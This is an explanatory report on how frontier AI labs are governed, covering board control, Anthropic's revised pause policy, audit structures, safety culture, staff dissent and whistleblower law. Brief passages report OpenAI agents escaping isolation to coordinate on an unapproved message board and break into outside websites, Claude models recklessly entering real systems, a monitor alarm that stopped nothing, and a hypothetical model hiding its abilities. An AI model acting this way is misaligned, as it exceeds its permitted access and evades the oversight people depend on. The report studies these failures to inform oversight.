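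An outsider can't trace a decision nearly as far at Google DeepMind. Stelling and colleagues note that its framework leaves reviews to "appropriate corporate governance bodies" without naming them. In 2025, the company described an AGI Safety Council led by its co-founder Shane Legg, but the framework doesn't specify who could overrule that council.

### Who can dismiss whom

OpenAI began as a non-profit and is still controlled by one, the OpenAI Foundation. Since a restructuring in October 2025, the foundation has had the right to appoint and remove the directors of OpenAI Group, the company that builds the models. The foundation held about 26 per cent of the shares at that point, slightly less than Microsoft, so its control comes from special voting rights. OpenAI Group is a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders'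 profits.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained further conditions before allowing the restructuring. The company's directors must consider only its mission when deciding questions of safety and security. The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the foundation and can halt a release. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sat on the foundation's board but not on the company's. Almost all the other directors sat on both boards, so the foundation's power to dismiss the company's directors was held largely by those same directors. The conditions required somewhat more separation between the boards within a year.

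OpenAI reportedly paused a large training run in August 2026. The pause would be evidence of a working check only if the committee or someone else had forced it on executives who wanted to continue, since executives can also stop a run for technical or commercial reasons.

Anthropic, also a public benefit corporation, gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust power over the board in stages. Under the original plan, described in Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the trustees would elect one of five directors at first and eventually three. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security, and arrangements to prevent them from having a financial stake in the company. The trustees choose their own successors. Anthropic announced that the trustees had appointed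 Ben Bernanke, former chair of the US Federal Reserve.

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026. According to its preliminary prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trust keeps the right to elect and remove a majority of the directors. A company owned by the seven co-founders gets 50.1 per cent of the votes on other shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors, and selling more shares doesn't dilute that percentage. If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote, their votes generally follow those of ordinary shareholders, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026), from the newsletter Popular AI. Bostrom's plan for open global investment relies partly on shareholders' votes, but people who bought Anthropic's shares on the stock market can't outvote its founders.

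The prospectus promises the trust a majority of the *authorised* board seats, so the trust has an actual majority only if it keeps enough of them filled. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong post from before the listing, lists seven seats, four of them for the trust to fill. One of those four was empty in early October, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, was entitled to break a tie. On those terms, the trust's directors could not have outvoted the others.

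The trust can't order Anthropic to hold back a model, because it has no authority over strategy or daily management. It would have to persuade its directors to intervene, or replace them with people who would. Anthropic's 2023 plan allowed large enough majorities of shareholders to change the trust without the trustees' consent. Whether they still could depends on the trust agreement, which was not public in October, according to loops.

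Trustees who choose one another are hard for investors to capture, but also hard for anyone else to hold to account. In Cox and colleagues' review of shared resources, monitors who answered to the people they protected had the best record, and Anthropic's trustees don't answer to the people they are meant to protect. Delaware law offers a limited alternative. Shareholders in a listed benefit corporation can sue its directors for failing to balance profit against its public purpose if together they own at least 2 per cent of the shares, or $2 million worth if that is less. Someone who owns no shares can't bring that kind of suit, even if a model has harmed them.

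Google DeepMind has no comparably independent board of its own. Its head answers to Alphabet's management, and Alphabet's board can dismiss that company's chief executive. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, held just over half of its votes in 2025 through shares with ten votes each, so they can elect the whole board, whereas Anthropic's founders can elect only a minority of theirs. After Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the lab's founders spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Google ended those talks in 2021. Two years later, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI research group.

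| | Who can dismiss the chief executive | Who chooses those people | Known use of the power |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The company's board | The OpenAI Foundation | An earlier board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, but he returned within days |
| Anthropic | The company's board | The trust chooses most directors; the founders' company chooses the rest | The trust has appointed directors, with no publicly known removal |
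| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's management | Alphabet's board, which Page and Brin can elect | No publicly known dismissal over a safety decision |

### The week OpenAI's board used its power

In November 2023, OpenAI's non-profit board had six members and full legal control of the company. On the 17th, four of them dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Microsoft, which had promised OpenAI billions of dollars but had no seat on the board, offered to hire him and any colleagues who wanted to follow. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave. Four days after the dismissal, OpenAI agreed to take Altman back, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

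A law firm that OpenAI hired to review the board's dismissal of Sam Altman attributed it to a breakdown in trust. The firm concluded that the board had been entitled to dismiss Altman but that his conduct had not required it, and he rejoined the board in March 2024. The review also found that the decision had not arisen from concerns about the safety of OpenAI's products or the pace of its work, so the episode is weak evidence of what would happen if a board tried to stop a dangerous model. It is strong evidence that a board needs more than legal authority, because the directors could dismiss the chief executive but couldn't make the engineers stay or replace Microsoft's money and computers.

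Anthropic's trust would face the same problem. If the directors it elects dismissed the chief executive, they would still need employees and cloud suppliers to keep working with the company. The trustees have no financial interest in it, which makes them more willing to act against investors but leaves them with nothing to offer employees whose shares might lose much of their value.

OpenAI's directors might have done better with a smaller power. Ostrom's long-lived villages started with light penalties, while the directors went straight to the heaviest one available and explained it in a few vague sentences. Ordering a one-month delay to a single model would have hurt staff and investors much less, and the directors could have defended it by publishing a test result. The foundation's safety committee now has a power of this kind. Anthropic's trust has a milder one. It can order an outside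 review of a Risk Report, but the policy doesn't require the company to stop during the review.

Directors also need accurate information to know when to object. Keach Hagey's biography of Altman, *The Optimist* (2025), reports that he told the board a joint safety panel with Microsoft had approved three additions to GPT-4. When Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for proof, she found that the panel had approved only one.

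### How Anthropic rewrote its promise to pause

Anthropic's original policy of September 2023 was the best-known promise by an AI lab to pause its work. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the research organisation GovAI (the Centre for the Governance of AI), explains that the policy divided precautions into levels. It committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate precautions in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

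Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February and dropped that general commitment. It separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, it recommends that any developer whose models could automate AI research should make a strong argument that even the best-equipped foreign spies couldn't cause a catastrophe by stealing those models. Anthropic doesn't promise to meet that standard alone, but it does commit to measures such as ambitious security research and systematic tests of how its models behave.

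Anthropic's reason is that one careful lab can't make the world safe. If Anthropic stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and Anthropic would no longer be able to do safety research on the strongest models. Anthropic acknowledged in the policy that this situation had not yet arisen. It still promises to delay in certain circumstances, which depend on its rivals. The promise applies to "highly capable" models, which in version 3.0 meant those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one.

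| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have such a model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses its lead |
| Every competitor with such a model can make that argument | To delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |
| A competitor has a much better precaution that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To try hard to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
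| At least one competitor is close behind or ahead, and careless | No promise to delay |

The last row follows from the absence of any commitment for that case. That case is also the most dangerous, because it is the race that Armstrong and colleagues modelled. With three American labs at about the same level in December 2026, Anthropic can hardly claim to be clearly ahead. It would have to delay only if it had strong evidence that its rivals were careful, and rivals rarely give one another such evidence.

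Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should. A freedom to pause is worth much less to outsiders than a commitment, because they can't hold a company to something it may choose not to do. But a promise the company would abandon under pressure isn't worth much either, and if the company admits in advance that it would do so, governments can at least plan for it.

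The change was also smaller because the earlier promise was already conditional. Stelling and colleagues found that the 2025 version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI had a similar clause, and Meta promised to stop only if its model would "uniquely" make a catastrophe possible. Such clauses are reasonable for a single lab, but if every lab measures itself against the others, one lab's lapse lowers the standard for all of them, and the next lapse starts from that lower standard.

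Anthropic strengthened some checks as it weakened the promise. Its Risk Reports must explain why the benefits of its models justify the dangers, and external experts must review any report on a highly capable model that is heavily redacted. Since April, the trust has had the power to request such a review at other times and to approve or reject the reviewers, and it has received regular briefings. Other requirements became looser. In February, "separate internal reviewers" had to examine each report, and all staff with regular clearance could read it unredacted. By July, the policy required only internal feedback and guaranteed the full text to at least 200 employees, while the rest would get a lightly redacted version.

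How Anthropic dropped its pause commitment matters for any lab with a similar trust. Under the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose revisions, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The trustees could advise against the change, but they could not veto it.

### Three lines of defence

In *Three Lines of Defense against Risks from AI* (2022), Jonas Schuett, a researcher at GovAI, proposes that labs borrow a structure that banks and other large companies use to manage risk. The people who build and sell the models are responsible for controlling the risks they create. Specialists set standards, give advice and challenge decisions. Internal auditors test whether this arrangement works and report to the board instead of the chief executive.

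For Anthropic's hacking model, the engineers who trained it and the product managers who want to sell it would be responsible for making it safe. A risk team would question their tests and could demand more. An internal auditor would check whether the testers had enough time, whether their worst result appeared in the report, and whether anyone had pressured them to soften it. The auditor wouldn't need to be a better hacker than the testers to do this.

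Labs blur the roles of making safety decisions and challenging them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves releases, oversees compliance with the company's scaling policy and receives complaints about breaches of it. Stelling and colleagues couldn't tell which role the post was meant for. An officer who approves a release too readily is also the person best placed to notice the mistake. Anthropic partly deals with this by letting staff send complaints elsewhere, including to a director when the complaint is about the officer.

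Schuett's *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023) argues for internal auditors in particular. Boards usually learn about risk from the executives they are supposed to supervise, so they may not know when a safety process has failed. An audit team with its own access to records could tell the board, and employees could raise concerns with the team. Toner had to ask for proof of the safety panel's approvals herself, which an internal auditor would do routinely.

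Schuett acknowledges that internal audit has limits. It slows work down, executives can capture it, and its value depends on auditors who can recognise bad practices. Few people in AI can do this, and other labs will pay them well to build models. Large banks had internal auditors before the 2008 financial crisis, and many still took ruinous risks. In 2015, Isabella Arndorfer and Andrea Minto proposed in a paper for the Financial Stability Institute that external auditors and bank supervisors be treated as a fourth line, because they don't depend on the bank for promotion.

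The White House accord gives labs an external auditor, but they still need an internal one. External auditors typically visit at intervals and see only what they ask for, while an internal team can follow a release from its first tests. Because the internal team works for the company, a board would benefit from having both and letting them discuss their findings without executives present.

### What experts wanted and what companies wrote down

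Well before most labs had published a framework, experts broadly agreed on what labs should do. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey from April and May 2023 in which 51 of the 92 people invited from labs, universities and civil society judged 50 proposed practices. On average, 85 per cent of respondents agreed with each practice. About 98 per cent wanted external audits of models, tests for dangerous capabilities and risk assessments before release.

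People who worked at labs agreed more strongly (an average of 1.54 on a scale from −2 to 2) than academics (1.16) or people from civil society (1.36). Support was weakest for measures that would expose a lab to its competitors, such as notifying other labs or letting them scrutinise its work. A quarter of respondents didn't know whether labs should adopt enterprise risk management, the company-wide approach that includes Schuett's three lines. Schuett and colleagues chose people for their expertise in AI safety and governance, so the survey doesn't represent AI researchers in general. It is also easier to agree that labs should adopt a practice than to delay a product for it.

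The SaferAI researchers Stelling and colleagues later checked how much of this companies had put in writing. They assessed the frameworks of the twelve companies that had published one after promising to at a 2024 summit in Seoul. They scored each framework on 65 criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, from 0 for no mention to 100 for an exemplary commitment. A commitment worded "we may consider" scored lower than one worded "we will". One researcher first scored governance and another scored the rest, then two more checked the results for consistency. Governance, risk identification, risk analysis and risk reduction each counted for a quarter of the overall score.

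| Company | Overall | Governance | Internal audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34 | 49 | 25 |
| G42 (United Arab Emirates) | 24 | 38 | 25 |
| OpenAI | 33 | 35 | 0 |
| Microsoft | 18 | 25 | 50 |
| Nvidia | 16 | 23 | 0 |
| Amazon | 18 | 21 | 0 |
| Naver (South Korea) | 10 | 18 | 0 |
| xAI | 16 | 16 | 10 |
| Meta | 21 | 15 | 0 |
| Google DeepMind | 20 | 12 | 10 |
| Magic | 11 | 10 | 0 |
| Cohere | 8 | 7 | 0 |

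Companies could improve governance more easily than anything else, because at least one company had usually already written down a good version of each practice. A company that copied the best commitment on every governance criterion would score 75 on governance, compared with a median of 20. If a company with median scores did this and changed nothing else, its overall score would rise from about 18 to 32, almost level with OpenAI's. Copying the best commitments on risk analysis would earn a score of only 39 in that area, probably because nobody yet knows how to measure some of the dangers.

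The companies had different strengths. OpenAI scored 90 for its Safety Advisory Group and 90 for its board's oversight of risk, while Anthropic scored 25 for board oversight. Anthropic was the only company with a well-developed risk officer role and the only one with a substantial oversight body outside the board. No company promised to let external evaluators publish their findings without interference. Anthropic's later policy partly does this by letting reviewers of its Risk Reports publish anything that isn't confidential.

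The scores for risk culture, the habits that lead people to notice and report danger, were mostly low. Nvidia scored 75 for making attention to risk part of everyday work through interviews with engineers and regular safety drills. Anthropic and xAI scored 50, and eight of the twelve companies scored 10 or less. For protecting people who speak up, Anthropic and G42 scored 90, Microsoft and xAI scored 75, and OpenAI scored only 25 because its framework mentioned a whistleblowing policy but included no commitment against retaliation.

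These scores are based on published documents, so a careful company that publishes little will do badly, and a careless one can do well by writing firm promises. SaferAI also helped G42 write its framework, which may therefore fit SaferAI's criteria unusually well. Anthropic's scores are for the 2025 version of its policy and don't reflect the 2026 changes.

xAI's conduct shows how far documents and practice can diverge. It scored 75 for its promises to tell the public about risks, yet it released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without the usual report on the model's tests, despite having committed to share such results. An earlier draft of its framework had set specific limits on dangerous capabilities, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for hacking. The final version, published that August, left those limits out.

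## How culture and staff dissent affect safety inside labs

A safety framework can require a test, but whether a tired engineer double-checks an odd result, or a manager welcomes hearing about it, depends on safety culture. Safety culture is the set of shared habits that determine whether people in an organisation notice, report and act on danger. The term spread after advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency used it in their reports on the 1986 Chernobyl disaster.

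These habits matter because a warning can fail at several points. Suppose someone has to notice a danger, report it, convince a manager and get the work stopped. If each step succeeds 80 per cent of the time, the lab stops 41 per cent of the dangers it meets, compared with 81 per cent if each step succeeds 95 per cent of the time.

### From pathological to generative

The sociologist Ron Westrum sorted organisations by how they treat bad news. Managers punish the people who bring it in a "pathological" organisation, tend to ignore them in a "bureaucratic" one, and go looking for bad news in a "generative" one. Patrick Hudson, a psychologist who worked with oil companies, later expanded this into five stages. The table applies these stages to an imaginary lab where a tester finds that a new model has been hiding some of its abilities.

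| Stage | Attitude to safety | What happens to the tester's warning |
|---|---|---|
| Pathological | Safety matters only if someone might catch us | Her manager tells her to keep quiet |
| Reactive | Safety matters after an accident | The lab files her warning and reads it again when something goes wrong |
| Calculative | Safety means following the system | The lab records the result, finds that no rule forbids a release, and releases the model |
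| Proactive | People look for trouble before it causes harm | The lab delays the release and checks its other models for the same fault |
| Generative | Safety is part of everyone's ordinary work | The team that trained the model had asked her to look, and stops without being told |

Safety frameworks can take a lab to the calculative stage because they consist of procedures and thresholds. Moving beyond that stage is harder, and the stages include no method for doing so. The stages are also easier to apply in hindsight, since investigators usually diagnose a bad culture after an accident, when they already know which warnings were right.

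Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, look for lessons for AI in disasters from other industries. (AUC, or "area under the curve", is a common score for how well a model sorts cases.) They warn managers against treating culture as something to install, which the sociologist Susan Silbey had likened to installing an operating system. Culture can make it acceptable for a junior pilot to overrule a senior one, but the junior pilot's decision will stand only if the airline has already decided to accept a delay or a lost fare to avoid a crash.

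Kroll and colleagues therefore argue that permission to object is not enough. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, a few engineers warned repeatedly that launching in the cold made a failure more likely. They were free to say so, but pressure at NASA and its contractor kept their warnings from stopping the launch. Appointing an official critic may not help either, because in experiments a devil's advocate has little effect on a team that knows the objections aren't sincere. A critic needs independence, access to the facts, protection from retaliation and some real influence over the decision.

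Silicon Valley Bank's risk staff found in a stress test that a rise in interest rates would hurt the bank's bonds. They responded by changing the assumptions in their model, and the bank collapsed about two and a half years later. An AI lab that writes its own danger thresholds can likewise explain away the result when one of its AI models crosses a threshold.

Kroll and colleagues think worries about hypothetical future AI distract from the harms of real systems, so they would disagree with many dissenting lab employees about what to fear. But their point about dissent applies to both kinds of danger.

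### A lab that plans to stop

Some plans for building advanced AI use each generation of models to help make the next one safe. The lab tests a model, lets it assist with safety research under close supervision, and then decides whether a more capable one would be safe to train. Even if the technical side works, the lab has to be able to stop at any step and stay stopped until it knows whether continuing is safe, because otherwise it would go ahead regardless of what it found.

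When a lab decides to pause, hundreds of engineers lose their main task. Some will keep making models more capable unless the lab gives them other work, and if they fear for their jobs, they will press for an early restart. Those who think the pause is a mistake can take what they know to a rival, which would slow the lab without making the world safer. A manager who foresees these problems will be tempted to delay the decision. The lab therefore needs to work out beforehand what people will do during a pause and whether their jobs are secure, and most of its leading researchers have to accept the reasons for stopping.

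Someone also has to notice when it is time to act. The signs may be subtle, and people are especially slow to see facts that would force them to abandon a plan. A long period without an accident makes them slower still. According to one account, scientists at a laboratory that handled the virus behind Covid-19 put off replacing filters and batteries, and sometimes worked through the night, even though they had trained for a month and worked in pressurised suits. Rules that seem excessive encourage such lapses, because staff who think one precaution exists only to protect their employer from blame stop taking the others seriously.

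Such habits change slowly. One group of five hospitals in Iowa reported a large fall in serious safety failures, but only after its managers had worked on it for about eight years. Hospitals also have an easier task, because a patient's death is plain to see and nobody wants it. A lab that began a similar programme today would finish around 2034. If its leaders expect dangerous models before then, they need to start now and make this work one of their top three priorities. When managers ask for both speed and reliability, staff can blame a failure at one on the demands of the other.

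There are two good objections to this argument. The first is that aircraft carriers and reactors, the usual examples of high-reliability organisations, repeat procedures that their crews know well, whereas a lab is making something new. Companies that design chips or self-driving cars may be a better guide. They often have a separate team, sometimes larger than the design team, whose job is to find faults, and a car company may first run a new car on a few streets in good weather. The second objection is that careful cultures mostly develop under strict regulation, so a lab is unlikely to develop one by itself. The nuclear industry's experience with INPO fits that view.

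### The summer's break-ins

OpenAI asked the evaluator METR to investigate its agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July. METR found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had been communicating on an unapproved message board. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion piece by campaigners who support AI whistleblowers, says that OpenAI had already caught agents breaking out of their confinement to work together but still didn't monitor the reasoning that agents wrote down as they worked. If that is right, the company missed the kind of early warning that a proactive organisation acts on.

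OpenAI was also slow to tell outsiders. Koch says the company disclosed the break-in only after Hugging Face announced it. Later reports described intrusions into a German-language wiki, an Australian Medicare site and American government websites, and at least one incident remained undisclosed for weeks until outside investigators found it. Sam Altman responded to criticism of the delays by saying, "We have not been as fast as we would have liked."

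OpenAI is now reviewing 50 petabytes of records to find out what happened, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). The review is a serious attempt to learn, but it also suggests that OpenAI had been recording far more than anyone was reading.

The Chinese outlet 新智元, in *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, summarises a former employee's account of a later failure, in which the monitoring system raised an alarm during a training run but nothing shut the model down. Someone stopped the run by hand two and a half hours later. An agent taking one action a second would have taken 9,000 actions in that time.

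Between late July and early September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models had entered real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's own assessment judged that the models had behaved badly, because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment. It is a good sign that Anthropic looked beyond the convenient explanation of a set-up mistake, but it was judging its own products, and the four cases don't include another that British government testers reported.

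MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that both companies paused some evaluations while they added monitoring and other safeguards. Their first announcements came about a week apart, so the rival labs had made similar mistakes without being able to warn each other. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report near misses confidentially to NASA, which has no power to punish them. The labs had nothing comparable that summer. The federal reporting system that followed the White House accord may fill part of the gap, although reporting to an official who warns labs against late reports is less reassuring than reporting to NASA.

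### Trial and error at OpenAI

David Robinson, the former employee who described the late shutdown, thinks such failures follow from OpenAI's method of releasing a model, looking for problems and improving its safeguards, which it calls iterative deployment. Bot Mutiny quotes his objection that this "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and his view that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. Robinson led the drafting of OpenAI's current safety framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 model launches. He resigned after three and a half years and explained why in *The Atlantic* in October.

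A company can get better at preventing accidents and still do more harm. If the number of failures halves each year but each failure does three times as much damage as the year before, total damage rises by half every year. Trial and error is useful because millions of users find faults that no test would, but it stops being reasonable when a single error could be too large to recover from.

Robinson wants labs to run like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slow, careful planning, so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. He would also hold back much stronger systems until researchers had better ways to ensure that models behave safely when nobody is watching. He wrote that he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of keeping aircraft, reactors or the financial system safe. One employee can't know everyone in a large company,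 but OpenAI could easily respond by naming such people.

Drew Pusateri, a spokesman for OpenAI, replied that the company doesn't let its models become more capable than it can safely manage, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". He listed stronger security in research and testing, more work with outside evaluators, and monitoring that should catch worrying behaviour earlier in training. These changes address several of the summer's failures, but not Robinson's complaint that he and his colleagues were too busy "sprinting" to consider larger reforms.

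Kroll and colleagues describe this kind of constant rushing as a recurring cause of disasters. Their example is the American submarine *Scorpion*, which was lost after the navy cut safety work from an overhaul to get it back to sea sooner. Robinson concluded that much of the pressure for safety has to come from outside the company.

OpenAI has given at least one critic a formal role. In September, Paul Christiano, who used to lead its alignment research, joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and its Safety and Security Committee. 新智元 reports that when he joined, he warned that AI's rapid progress could very soon lead to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control. Unlike Robinson, he has a vote on whether to halt a release. Outsiders will learn little about how useful his vote is until the committee disagrees with the executives.

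### The colleagues who agreed with Jacob Coxon

Jacob Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly. He complained that their safety work was inadequate under so much competitive pressure. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that he did not accuse them of faking it. Researchers see the hazards and continue because they expect a rival to go faster if they stop. He also thought private companies shouldn't be making this decision alone.

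According to Kanchwala's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*, Coxon left two months before his shares would have vested. That makes it harder to dismiss him as someone who developed moral objections only after getting rich, a charge some internet users made against Robinson.

People who still worked at Anthropic publicly agreed with Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, wrote that Coxon was correct and personally estimated the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. Egypt Independent's *Anthropic AI researcher Jacob Coxon quits, sparking greater concerns about AI safety* (2026) reports that an employee wrote "This is what we've all been saying" in an internal chat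 that *The New York Times* saw.

In *I Agree With Jacob*, Paddo (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. Paddo notes that Amodei then published a plan under which Anthropic would keep building. The company had recently promised to put safety before speed when the two conflict.

A pathological organisation would not have tolerated this discussion. But if the main danger is a race between companies, a frank discussion inside one of them can't remove it. Employees who reject Anthropic's reasons for not stopping development on its own can argue, resign or organise. Those who accept the reasons can ask little more of their managers than to work for an agreement with the other labs.

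### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Their accounts appear in Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, and in Koch's article.

| Employee | Work at OpenAI | Reason OpenAI gave, by the employee's account |
|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak | Technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in | The way he communicated with METR |
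| Mikita Balesni | The same investigation, and an agreement between companies to keep models' reasoning readable | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations |
| Jasmine Wang | Programme manager on the safety team | She had opened an executive's email |

Korbak says talking to METR was his job. Wang says OpenAI had given her access to the email account for recruiting and did not revoke it when she asked. She says she opened the message by accident and reported it within minutes. In a joint letter, the three denied leaking concerns about OpenAI's Astra model to the press. They feared the company would use their dismissal to justify giving outside auditors less access.

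OpenAI disputes this. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct that clearly broke its rules on handling information, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or the break-in. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) quotes the company's statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI has not said publicly what information the three mishandled or how.

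Outsiders can't tell who is right. A lab has good reasons to guard its secrets, because a careless employee could help a thief copy a model, and an investigator who works with outsiders has more chances to break the rules. Joshua Achiam, who had left his job as OpenAI's chief futurist in July, took a sensible middle position. According to the Chinese site 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), he didn't think safety researchers should be free to disclose any technical secret, but he thought that judging such a drastic step depended heavily on what kind of information was involved.

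The dismissals could discourage other staff from sharing information even if OpenAI was justified. People report problems more readily when they know which mistakes their employer will forgive and which it will punish. A colleague who briefs METR now knows that two people who worked on the investigation lost their jobs, but not which actions led to their dismissal, so she will probably share less than she is allowed to. OpenAI could reduce the damage without publishing secrets by letting someone independent, such as the foundation's safety committee, examine the evidence and report whether contact with evaluators played any part in the dismissals.

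### Why researchers have bargaining power

Unlike most employees who object to company policy, the best AI researchers are hard to replace. In the game Mukhopadhyay and colleagues studied, leaders exploited members they could replace. A lab that loses a top researcher may have a vacancy for months, and a competitor may hire that researcher. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reports that competition for these researchers has pushed some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. An OpenAI investor told her that chief executives have to put safety first and accept regulation to keep them.

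Staff have also used this power collectively. More than 1,000 people backed a petition on "pacing the frontier", and employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed other open letters at important moments in their companies' dealings with government. Some have organised through encrypted chats and private dinners, and urged their executives to pause development.

Curi reports that researchers and other employees take some credit for several changes. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI-industry political group that some researchers had criticised. OpenAI went from resisting state regulation to backing a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, an auditing bill in California. Researchers at Anthropic complicated the company's attempts to reach a deal with the Pentagon.

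OpenAI acknowledges a lot of internal debate but says its positions depend on what it sees in its own technology and how fast that technology is advancing. Executives were also responding to a public backlash and to the summer's incidents, and some had concluded that regulation was coming anyway. Staff pressure may have been decisive, but nobody can separate its effect from that of these other factors. The reported changes all concern politics and contracts, and none involved researchers forcing a lab to halt a training run or withhold a model.

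Staff dissent is a fragile check on the labs. A researcher's threat to leave is weaker if she would do the same work for a rival, and she loses money if a pause lowers the value of her shares. Her power will also shrink as AI models take over more research. And staff can use their power for purposes other than safety, as OpenAI's employees did when they helped Altman return in 2023.

Resigning in protest can make a lab less careful. Suppose 30 people on a team of 100 would object to a reckless release. If 15 of them leave and only one in ten of their replacements would object, the team has 16 or 17 objectors left. The resignations might still be worthwhile if they lead to a new law, but the remaining objectors have a harder job.

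The researchers are also unelected. Officials in Washington have complained that researchers make companies inconsistent, and one source close to the administration said they had "neutered" OpenAI. People who welcome the researchers' influence on safety might object if the researchers used it to block a regulation those people supported. Researchers know more than almost anyone about the risks, which is a good reason to hear them, but outsiders that a bad model might harm, such as hospitals, have no say in a staff petition.

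### What the law protects

California's SB 53 has given lab employees some whistleblower protection since January 2026. A developer may not punish a covered employee for reporting what she has reasonable cause to believe is a breach of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety arising from a catastrophic risk. She can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate or correct the problem. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, tell the person who used it each month what they are doing about the report, and update their directors every quarter.

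If the employee sues and shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. This demanding standard makes an unexplained dismissal risky for an employer.

The protection also covers only employees whose work is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A pretraining researcher such as Coxon might not qualify, although California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law to the authorities. His broader complaint, that the industry is moving too fast, might not count as a specific danger. SB 53 also doesn't list journalists, social media or private evaluators such as METR among those an employee may report to. Someone in Korbak's position would therefore have a stronger claim after reporting a danger to the attorney general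 than after reporting it to an auditor the company had hired to look for such dangers.

The EU's whistleblower protection law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It also protects people who go public in some circumstances, such as when the authorities fail to act on their report or the public is in imminent danger. Neither California nor the EU gives employees the right to stop a training run.

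### The objections nobody hears about

Public resignations have become common. Jan Leike, who led alignment at OpenAI, left in 2024, saying that safety had lost out to "shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*). In a single week of February 2026, at least four senior people left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI with public farewells, though their reasons varied, according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026). Because people leave for different reasons, the lab with the most public departures does not necessarily have the worst culture.

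Labs that respond very differently to safety objections can have the same number of public resignations. Suppose staff at one lab raise 200 objections in a year and managers act on 180, while staff at another raise 40 and managers act on 20. Each lab has rejected 20 objections, so if one rejection in ten leads to a public resignation, each loses two people, and newspapers report the same story about both. A third lab, where staff are too afraid to object, would lose nobody for this reason.

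The public record may understate or overstate how often internal dissent works, because both successes and failures go unreported. A researcher who persuades her manager to delay a release has no reason to tell the press, and confidentiality rules may forbid it. Many people whose objections fail also stay quiet, because they have shares to lose or hope to win the next argument. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements allowed it to cancel the vested shares of former employees who criticised the company, so silence from people who left before then is poor evidence that they were content. OpenAI dropped the terms after they became public and said it had never used them.

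Labs could supply better evidence by publishing how many formal objections staff made, how many changed a decision and how long staff waited for an answer. An auditor could check a sample, including some objections that managers overruled. The numbers would need careful interpretation. When the Harvard organisational researcher Amy Edmondson compared hospital nursing teams in the 1990s, the better-led teams reported more medication errors, apparently because their nurses were more willing to admit them. A lab whose staff file more objections each year may be getting safer, and auditors should visit any lab that reports none.
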